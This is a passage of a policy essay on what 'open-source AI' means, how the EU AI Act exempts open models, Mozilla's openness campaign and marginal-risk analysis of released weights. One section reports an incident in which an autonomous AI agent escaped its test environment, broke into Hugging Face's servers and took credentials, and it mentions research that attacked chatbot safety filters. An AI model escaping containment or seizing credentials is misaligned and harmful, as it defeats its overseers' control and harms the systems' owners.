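The Open Source Initiative was founded in 1998. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), its purpose was to promote open source, maintain a definition of it and approve licenses. The Initiative adapted its definition from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system. A program either meets the definition or doesn't. Seger and colleagues list ten criteria, including free access to the source code and permission to make altered versions.

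Source code is the text programmers write, which another program turns into a file a computer can run. The definition requires developers to share the code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Anyone who has it can see how the program works, change any part of it and rebuild it.

No single part of a model allows all of this. The weights are like a compiled program in that nobody can see how the model works by reading them, but they are also like source code because people change a model by training its weights further. Rebuilding the model would take the training code, the data, and details of the settings, the filtering and the later rounds of training.

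A developer can publish any of these parts and keep the others private. In February 2023 Meta published code for LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. EleutherAI published the data and code for Pythia, a set of 16 language models, along with 154 versions of each model saved at different points in training. It trained all the models on the same data in the same order, so researchers can study how a model's behavior develops and how much of its training text it can reproduce.

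### The rival definitions

In the broadest sense, an open-source model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the license. Seger and colleagues used the term in roughly this way in GovAI's report. Anderljung and colleagues' argument about proliferation likewise depends on whether people can get the weights, not on the license terms.

This usage is now common well beyond GovAI. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source" in AI refers primarily to open weights, unlike in traditional software, and applies the term to a Moonshot model. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls an earlier Moonshot model "open-weight".

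The Open Source Initiative published a much stricter standard, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, in October 2024. People must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms practical, the Open Source Initiative requires three things from the developer:

- The weights and other parameters, under terms that the Initiative approves.
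- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data.
- "Data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must describe all the training data, including any the developer can't share, but need not include the data itself. It must explain how the developer obtained, selected and labeled the data, list any that is public or that others can buy or get from third parties, and say where to find it.

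The same requirements apply to a model or a set of weights on its own. A model released only as weights is therefore not an "Open Source model" under the Initiative's definition, however generous its license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) concludes that most models under popular permissive licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow nearly any use, are only open-weight. In 2023 the Initiative objected to Llama 2 because of its license. Under the 2024 definition, Llama 2 would fail even if Meta removed every restriction, because Meta did not describe its training data in nearly the detail required.

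### The dispute over training data

Some critics thought the new definition too weak. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that defends free software, argued that a description of the data falls short of what the original definition demanded. Someone who builds a similar dataset from a description still lacks the original and can't reproduce how the developer built the system. Some members of Debian said that most models meeting the new definition would fail Debian's own rules, because nobody may redistribute their training data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports both objections. According to *MusGO* (2025), a paper on openness in music-generating models, some advocates of open data see the lack of a requirement to release training data as openwashing.

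The Open Source Initiative replied in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not equivalent to source code. It wrote that data matters for studying a system, but practitioners don't necessarily use it when they modify a trained model. Ayah Bdeir, Mozilla's head of AI strategy, defended the data rule by saying that it requires more than many supposedly open-source models provide, as ADMIN Magazine reported in *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024).

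Each side is right about a different freedom. People who want to modify a model usually fine-tune its weights with new data of their own, so they don't need the developer's. People who want to study a model may need the developer's training data. In 2022 a reporter found that Lensa, an app that turns photographs into flattering portraits, produced sexualized images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, so she could find specific images in it that encouraged the behavior. She could hardly have done that with only a written description of the data.

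But a rule that required the data itself would exclude some useful models. A hospital could not publish the patient records used to train a medical model, though it could publish the weights, the code and a description of the records. The Initiative's compromise seems reasonable for such cases, but it is harder to justify for a company that could lawfully share its data and prefers not to. The definition also requires a list of public sources, which helps, but few people could afford to train a large model from that list to check whether it would be "substantially equivalent".

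Others don't treat openness as a yes-or-no question. The Model Openness Framework sorts models into three tiers by how many of their parts the developer has published, while the Digital Public Goods Alliance adds requirements about ethical use, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) explains. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), such as the one BLOOM was released under, let people use and adapt a model but forbid certain harmful uses. Graded scales describe models better than a single label does, but a law that grants an exemption still needs a cutoff.

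### Openwashing and what a company gains by it

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) both describe a debate about openwashing, which means claiming a reputation for openness that a release hasn't earned. The second paper lists policymakers, regulators and consumers as the people companies hope to influence. Using the word loosely isn't always openwashing. Seger and colleagues did so, but they told their readers and weren't selling anything.

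Publishing a model's weights benefits a company commercially, whatever it calls the release. One benefit is that outsiders improve the model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, described another. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone.

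The "open-source" label brings companies trust and political goodwill. Customers may assume that they can build on an "open-source" model forever and at any scale, then discover a limit in the license. Legislators who associate the term with volunteers may write an exemption that a very large company can use. The exemption in the AI Act gave companies another reason to want the label.

### How open source entered the AI Act

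The Commission's original proposal banned certain practices, required disclosure for systems such as chatbots and applied most of its duties to high-risk systems. It placed no duties on a developer who published a model as a component. The Council, which represents the member governments, then extended the draft to "general purpose AI systems", including those supplied as open-source software.

In its 2023 position, the European Parliament exempted open-source components supplied without charge and said that hosting them in a public repository did not count as putting them on the market. But it denied the exemption to foundation models and added Article 28b, which gave their developers a long list of duties.

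On July 26, 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future objected in a paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, to duties in Article 28b that they thought open projects could not meet. The biggest obstacle was a quality management system, which normally requires a planned final product and staff who know the law. Independent auditors would cost money that volunteers don't have, and a project that borrows its computers can't measure their energy use itself. Nobody could promise to keep a model's documents for ten years on behalf of a group with no legal existence, which EleutherAI had been for nearly three years.

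These are strong objections to applying the duties to volunteers, but weaker ones to applying them to Meta, which had published Llama 2 eight days earlier and had its own lawyers, auditors and data centers. The six organizations seem to have recognized this, because they asked for two tiers. All foundation models on the market would meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. Models that companies deployed commercially, or that passed a threshold set by a new AI Office, would also face the remaining duties. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) described the aim as balancing safeguards against the value of open development, in time for that autumn's negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission.

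The paper also asked that collaborating on open-source components and posting them in public repositories not subject anyone to the Act. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub explained the worry behind this request, which was that the Act might treat projects early in the chain as if they were commercial products or finished systems.

The negotiations lasted until December. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise kept binding rules but placed most of the burden on the largest models, much as the July paper had suggested. A later draft, which Algolia's *Article 2* reproduces, omitted the sentence about foundation models from its open-source clause. The negotiators covered those models in a separate chapter, as "general-purpose AI models".

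### What the final Act exempts

The Act has separate exemptions for AI systems and for the models inside them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are marketed or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as some kinds of manipulation, and Article 50 covers transparency toward the public, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. An open-source license therefore does not exempt a company that uses a model to sort job applicants.

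Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three more exemptions. Under Article 25(4), suppliers of open-source tools don't need a written agreement with the makers of high-risk systems, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) lift three duties from developers of open-source general-purpose models. The table compares an ordinary open-source model with one that has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models.

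| Duty of the developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents on training and testing for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build the model into their products | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
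| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | No | Yes |

This is narrower than the general exemption that Bommasani and colleagues understood the negotiators to have agreed in December 2023. It also goes further than the July paper requested by relaxing the requirement for technical documentation, which the six organizations had listed among their basic requirements for models on the market.

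The Act's recitals are a non-binding introduction that explains the lawmakers' intentions. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and lawmakers considered a model already transparent if its weights, its architecture and information on its use are public.

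The argument about growth is sound, particularly for small developers, but the argument about transparency is weaker. The exemption removes the requirement to document how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, none of which can be learned from the weights. In *Recital 104*, as published by the European Commission, lawmakers kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data. The same reasoning would have supported keeping at least the requirement to document testing.

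Recital 104 also explains that models with systemic risk lose the exemption because transparency and an open-source license are not sufficient reason to excuse their developers. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. A license doesn't show whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and publishing the weights makes evaluation more urgent because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

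Even so, some of the extra duties are hard to apply to published weights. A developer can protect its weights from theft only until it publishes them. It can report the serious incidents it hears about, but it has no record of what people do with their own copies. The Act does not forbid the release, but the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to do most of its useful work under these rules before publication, which is roughly what the proliferation argument recommends.

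The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later, and developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the exemption, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows.

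### Which licenses the Commission accepts

The European Commission supplied the missing definition on July 18, 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A license qualifies if it lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If one of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission gave four examples of terms that disqualify a license:

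- a limit to noncommercial or research use;
- a ban on distributing the model;
- a restriction that starts when a product passes a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial license for particular uses.

The third example almost exactly describes Llama 2's clause on companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta can advertise a model with such a clause as open source but can't claim the exemption for it.

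The Commission was more lenient about safety. It allows terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A developer may also verify users before they download a model, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, rejects any restriction on fields of use, so a well-drafted RAIL license could probably meet the Commission's criteria but not the Initiative's. Llama 2's use policy might have been acceptable to the Commission on its own, at least the parts about weapons and malware, though its blanket ban on military uses looks harder to defend as proportionate.

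This leniency seems to conflict with another paragraph, in which the Commission wrote that a license should allow use without any restrictions except those about attribution and sharing on the same terms. Taken literally, that would rule out the safety terms. The Commission presumably meant them as an exception, but a developer who relies on them takes some risk until a court has ruled.

Charging money can also end the exemption. A developer loses it by giving the model free to academics but charging businesses, or by offering it only on a website that charges or shows advertisements. Requiring users' personal data for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only for the model's security. But a company may sell optional support, or a premium version with more features, alongside a free model. Moonshot can therefore charge for its API without losing the exemption for that reason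 alone.

### Weights that are "widely available"

Biden's executive order of October 2023 avoided the dispute over what counts as open source by seeking input on powerful models with "widely available" weights. That description doesn't depend on license terms, so it fits Llama 2 as well as it fits a model with no license restrictions.

The phrase "widely available" also covers cases that no definition of open source can, because it depends on whether people have the files, whatever the developer intended. By the spring of 2023, LLaMA's weights were widely available even though Meta had not published them and its license forbade commercial use. But "widely" is vague. A model that a developer has sent to 2,000 approved laboratories might or might not qualify, and a model that everyone may download but that takes a room full of chips to run is widely available only in a limited sense.

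### Five models under each definition

Mistral 7B (2023) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) both have the Apache 2.0 license, but neither company published its training data or a full account of it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, published the data and training code of its OLMo models as well as the weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it in July 2026.

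| Model | Public weights (GovAI's usage and the US phrase) | License free of restrictions on users and uses | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | EU exemption for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | No | No, because of the user limit |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | No, data and training code missing | Yes, if the rules cover so small a model |
| OLMo | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the Initiative's early review | Yes |
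| gpt-oss | Yes | Yes | No, data and training code missing | Probably |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | Doubtful | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

The entries for OLMo rest on slides from a January 2025 presentation of the definition, hosted by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open source in organizations. The slides list OLMo and Pythia as examples of open-source AI, and Llama and Mixtral, a later model from Mistral, as non-compliant. However, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* counts OLMo 2 among the models that fall short, which is surprising given how much the institute publishes.

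The last column depends partly on a model's size. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for every token. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, trained on two trillion tokens, therefore took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The 7-billion version took about 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, just under the threshold, so Meta might have no obligations for it under these rules even without an exemption. Epoch AI estimates that training the larger gpt-oss model took 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

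Kimi K3 is the hardest to classify. Xinhua reported a company statement that developers may freely download, run and adapt it "for internal research or end-user product creation." If the license limits people to those two purposes, it does not allow use for every purpose, and a company that wanted to sell access to the model might need Moonshot's permission. The amount of computing used to train K3 is a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. K3 has 2.8 times as many weights. If Moonshot trained it on as much text, with the same share of its weights active at a time, the total would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. This is a rough guess, but even if it is too high, the Commission would have grounds to consider designating K3 because the model ranked third in the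 world on one independent index.

### License terms or access to weights

A rule that burdens developers because their models may be dangerous should depend on who can get the weights and what the model can do, rather than on license terms. Suppose a law had required safety tests before any "open-source" release and used the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta could have avoided the tests for Llama 2 because of the user limit in its license, while the Allen Institute would have had to test a weaker model because it had published more. Any developer could have avoided the tests by adding one restrictive clause to its license, even though criminals would ignore the clause.

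The best argument for considering the license is that most people obey the law, so a noncommercial license keeps a model out of products that millions of people use. Many ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, come from such products. But a government can regulate those products directly, as the AI Act does with high-risk systems, without having to infer the danger from the model's license.

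The license does matter for exemptions that reward a public contribution. A start-up can build a business on Mistral 7B without asking anyone, but not on a model licensed only for research. If the EU lifts duties to encourage this kind of reuse, it is right to refuse the exemption to developers who forbid it. One strange result is that a university that publishes a small model for noncommercial use has to write technical documents that OpenAI can skip for gpt-oss, although OpenAI could far more easily afford to write them.

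The EU's other reason for the exemption, transparency, supports a stricter test than the Commission's. OLMo and gpt-oss get the same exemption, yet outsiders can examine how the Allen Institute trained OLMo and must rely on OpenAI's own account for much of how it trained gpt-oss. This difference could matter considerably for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous material out of training data gives unusually durable protection, and outsiders can check a developer's filtering only if they can see the data or the code that filtered it. Lifting the documentation duties only for developers who meet something like the Initiative's definition would fit the stated purpose better. It would also shrink the exemption to a handful of projects, since very few developers publish that much.

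A rule based on access would also have to classify developers who restrict downloads to approved applicants. These developers would want to count as closed, and the Commission's tolerance for user verification shows that officials see some value in such checks. But when the approved group is large, the checks offer little protection against a dangerous model, because a single recipient can pass on the files. A rule meant to limit risk would therefore have to cover large restricted releases as well as public ones. It would have covered Meta's program for sharing LLaMA with researchers even before the weights leaked.

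## The Mozilla statement and the argument that openness makes AI safer

European lawmakers exempted open-source models from some duties because they expected such models to help research and the economy. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made a bolder claim, that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated the statement and published it on October 31, 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit.

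### The text of the statement

The signatories conceded that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. But they argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer.

The signatories compared open models with proprietary technology but never mentioned the main point of GovAI's July paper, that nobody can recall published weights. They also treated access and scrutiny as the same thing, although a company can let auditors examine a model without releasing its weights, and a widely downloaded model may go unexamined.

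The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent society-wide harm. Almost no governance researchers had claimed that it was. Both GovAI papers praised the open release of less capable models, and Seger and colleagues wanted outside auditors for closed models. The signatories may have been thinking of the summit. A week later, Mozilla complained that the summit had started from fears about existential risk.

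The signatories warned that "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition, but they did not explain what kind they meant. They did not mention licensing, although Altman had suggested it in May and GovAI's researchers in July. Someone who wanted government licenses for a few extremely capable models could have signed the statement without contradicting themselves.

The signatories asked for investment in openness to speed up independent research into AI's abilities and harms, help regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the field. A government could pursue all of this and still keep some models closed. The signatories also wrote that they disagreed about how to manage and release open models. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people valued openness, but weak evidence of what they wanted done about any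 particular model.

### Who signed

A copy of the page from December 16, 2025 shows 1,821 signatures, at least four-fifths of them from the first week.

Some of the leading signatories worked for companies that published model weights, including Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and three people from Mistral. Others were among the industry's harshest critics, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan signed, as did Arvind Narayanan, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative also signed, three months after the Initiative had asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 open source.

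None of the first 82 signatories listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. Still, it is hard to dismiss the statement as lobbying by Meta, because several signatories had no stake in Meta's success and had often attacked companies like it.

### Mozilla's "third way"

In its November 7 post, Mozilla described a path between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear" that combined well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. Here it explicitly rejected licensing. It also criticized the summit for relying on companies to regulate themselves. It wanted competition authorities to act early, and pointed out that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI.

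The next day the Mozilla Foundation's president gave the Senate more detail in *AI Insight Forum* (Surman, 2023). He wrote that binding rules should cover small companies and open-source developers too, but that liability for harm should depend partly on whether the developer was a small nonprofit or a large company. He was skeptical of proposals to regulate only the products built on AI, because some flaws, such as bias, enter a model before anyone builds on it.

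In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, sent a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was collecting views under Biden's order. Nearly 50 groups and individuals signed, including science policy think tanks and campaigners against housing discrimination. They argued that open models benefit society and that the government should support openness. They also said that officials should compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones, and that rules should focus on how people deploy AI rather than on restricting what developers publish.

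The point about deployment is in tension with what Surman had told the Senate, though the two positions are compatible if a government lets developers publish freely but still holds them responsible for flaws they built in. That approach would not address GovAI's hardest case, a model so dangerous that no rule about deployment would be enough because the worst users would ignore it.

Kevin Bankston of the Center said that officials should be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models, because the benefits were rather clear while the risks, compared with those of closed models, were not. GovAI's researchers thought the same uncertainty was a reason to be cautious about publishing the models, since a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model, whereas a government can lift a needless restriction. Their argument is strong for a short delay but gets weaker as the delay grows,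 because a few companies could use the time to gain a position that would also be hard to reverse.

Mozilla continued to campaign for openness. It convened economists who urged governments to promote open-source AI, and in August 2024 it joined EleutherAI and Hugging Face in commenting on SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models (Mozilla, 2024). It also held meetings with Columbia on what openness means. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reported on the first meeting, and a journal published a version of its framework in 2026. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman explained that the framework treats openness as a matter of degree and judges safety by the whole system, including the safeguards around a model. That approach is sensible for a hospital or a bank but does little about people who mean to misuse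 a model.

### More people looking for flaws

The oldest argument for openness is that outsiders find flaws the developer missed. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims against what the model does, and can test attacks with the same tools an attacker would use. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies repeated the argument in an open letter to American lawmakers. They wrote that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not sign and that OpenAI backed the letter later.

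Open models can expose flaws in closed ones. Surman cited a 2023 study in which researchers used open models to develop a way of testing safety filters that also worked on popular proprietary chatbots. The chatbots' makers learned about a weakness they could work on, but the test was itself an attack that anyone who read the study could use.

Outsiders can also see less in a published model than the comparison with software suggests. As Paris and Rismani (2025) point out in *When Openness Fails*, people can't read weights as they read source code. Outsiders usually don't have the training data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider who shows that one of these models is biased may therefore be unable to explain why.

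Finding a flaw also doesn't repair the copies already in use. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, an unfixed flaw can make them all fail in the same way. Scrutiny of a published model therefore mostly improves the next one. That is useful, but it can't make up for a dangerous release.

### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability research depends most on having the weights. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognize as concepts. The paper also cites a method that reads and adjusts a model's internal states, which improved results by 18% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful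 answers.

As examples of research on stronger models, Casper and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of DeepSeek-R1, one by the interpretability company Goodfire. R1 reasoned at length before answering, so researchers could not have learned the same things from an older open model.

Other researchers need to modify a model to study how its behavior changes. Casper and colleagues cite several recent studies, including some from 2025, in which researchers elicited harmful behavior by modifying models that were fairly safe as published. Any developer deciding whether to publish a model needs such results. However, several of these studies used companies' fine-tuning APIs, without access to the weights. For the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, other people's weights would not have been enough, because the researchers needed to control the training data from the start.

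François and colleagues also list smaller obstacles. They found that some commercial services did not provide the model's probability scores, which some standard measures of how well a filter detects harmful text require. A company could fix this by adding the scores to its API. GovAI's proposed research API would go further, but the company would still choose the researchers and could change the model while they were studying it.

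This is the best argument for openness, and it supports publishing many models, but not every one. Researchers need strong models to study, but they don't need each new frontier model as soon as it is finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues likewise held that the benefits can't settle whether to publish a particular model.

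### Helping defenders prepare

François and colleagues quote officials at the US cybersecurity agency, who wrote that security experts generally think open-source security tools help defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers would often get the tools anyway. In July 2026, Hugging Face provided an example of how open models can help.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into the company's servers over a weekend and took credentials. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but when they sent it to leading commercial models for analysis, safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it themselves also meant they did not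 have to send stolen credentials or the attacker's data to another company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an attack.

The intruder was an agent built with OpenAI's technology that had escaped its test environment. An open model helped clean up the damage this closed model had done. But one incident can't show which kind of model helps attackers more, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in a lesson that favors open models, because its business is hosting them. It did write, though, that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

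The alternative is to give vetted defenders special access to closed models. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access program, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the article, wanted American companies to allocate capabilities more carefully instead of dropping their safeguards. Special access would work well for organizations that apply before an attack. A small company that has never heard of the program would probably be left without access, though it might also lack the hardware and staff to run a large open model.

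Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions. Attackers would then have them too. That may be acceptable in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch the vulnerabilities they find, but not for a model that helped people make a pathogen.

### Dispersing control

The last argument, which follows from the signatories' warning about concentrated power, is that a few companies or governments could abuse advanced AI if they alone controlled it. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares people who depend on closed AI to tenants whose landlord can change the terms at any time. Open models also serve people companies ignore. Mozilla's 2026 report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

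Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, used a similar idea against the proliferation argument in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Congress in July 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian argued that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared were never customers. He is right that OpenAI can't cut anyone off from DeepSeek's models. But some misusers are customers, such as the people in Blumenthal and Hawley's letter who used ChatGPT for malware and fraud.

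Publishing a model's weights spreads control less widely than it appears to. Paris and Rismani note that when fine-tuning a model takes a great deal of computing power, most people can't modify it, whatever its license allows. Krikorian himself reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4% of the money. A company that publishes one model can also keep the next one closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

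The harder objection is that spreading control also spreads whatever harm the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that some models might allow acute misuse if developers published the weights, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers withheld them. The greater danger depends on the model, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety.

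Published weights may not be much protection against an abusive state, either. They let dissidents use AI without going through a company that the state can pressure. But police who want to monitor critics can download the same files, and no company could refuse the work or even know about it.

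## Marginal risk: what released weights add to existing dangers

The exchange between Tristan Harris and Zuckerberg over Llama 2 and biological weapons was a disagreement about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models, the internet and other tools. In December 2023, Bommasani and colleagues called marginal risk the critical question about open models. They wanted to compare open models with both closed models and older technology such as search engines. They found little rigorous evidence that open models add risk for most kinds of misuse, but said this did not mean they add none.

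*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the marginal-risk comparison into a six-step method, and the US Commerce Department later used the concept in its own report on open weights. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which published or hosted open models. But GovAI's researchers could hardly object to the comparison itself, since Anderljung and colleagues' own definition of a dangerous capability relied on the same idea. The two sides still disagreed about which baseline to use and who had to produce the evidence.

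### The six steps

1. Threat: name the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have.
2. Existing risk: find out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Existing defenses: describe what already limits it, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Evidence of added risk: show what an open model lets people do that they could not do otherwise, and whether the existing defenses would stop it.
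5. Ease of new defenses: consider how defenders could respond, including with open models of their own.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the analysis takes for granted.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. One was the GovAI report's discussion of cyberattacks, which described malware in broad terms without saying who would use it, and did not compare open models with closed ones or with information online. The only study they judged complete was about child sexual abuse images. They found the other six insufficient by themselves to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

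They also listed limits of their method. The method can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. It is therefore a way to check a claim about a known harm, but a developer needs some other way to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

### Phishing, step by step

In spear phishing, criminals send emails tailored to each recipient. In a 2023 study, Hazell examined how language models could help them. He clearly identified the threat as people with few skills who plan the fraud and have a model write the emails. He was less clear about the existing risk, giving examples of successful scams but no estimate of the damage they do. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether a 10% increase would matter.

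Email services already filter suspicious messages, and browsers and operating systems block much of the malware that gets past them. Hazell said little about how well these defenses work. Bommasani and colleagues thought they mattered more than the wording of the email, because the malware that comes with it does the damage. Their argument holds for infected attachments but is weaker for a message that asks an accountant to pay a supplier's invoice into a new account, because that kind of fraud relies entirely on the wording.

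How much risk released weights appear to add depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal writes and sends 10,000 emails. Filters stop 95% of them, and 2% of the 500 people who receive one fall for it, so there are 10 victims. If an open model writes better emails and 3% fall for them, there are 15. If a closed model writes just as well but refuses one request in five, and the criminal writes those emails by hand, there are 14. The open model therefore adds five victims compared with no model, but one compared with the closed model.

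In practice a closed model would probably refuse few of these requests, since a convincing email to an accountant looks like ordinary office work. Hazell discussed using AI to detect scams, and some defenses are simpler, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details. But he did not examine his assumptions, including that existing defenses would fail, or consider that writing such emails might already be cheap without AI.

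Open weights seem to add little to the danger of the emails themselves. That could change as models take over more of the fraud, choosing targets and answering their replies. A company that hosts the model might notice an account holding thousands of such conversations, but nobody would notice them on a private machine.

### Where the added risk was larger

Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older AI techniques. But people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the model with others who had no technical skill. Closed models' safeguards worked relatively well against this use, and several real cases had already involved open models.

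| Harm | Added risk of open models, as judged in 2023–24 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No evidence that it made societies more vulnerable | Spreading it is harder than writing it |
| Automated search for software flaws | Low | Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders can use the models too |
| Voice-cloning scams | Unclear | Ordinary scams are already common, but closed services can trace a recording to a customer |
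| Sexual images of real people | Considerable | Open models make them easy, and their safeguards are easy to remove |

Many of these image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop their spread. They preferred action against versions tailored to make such images and against the sites that distribute them. Bommasani and colleagues noted that a licensing rule for models trained with a lot of computing power would miss image models, which need far less. The 2023 licensing proposals therefore did not cover the models behind the best-documented harm.

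Kapoor and colleagues stated that their judgment about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Both assumptions looked safer in early 2024, when ChatGPT and Llama 2 could each spot a flaw in a short piece of code, than in 2026, after Epoch AI used an open-weight model to attack Firefox.

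### Biological weapons: a study without a control group

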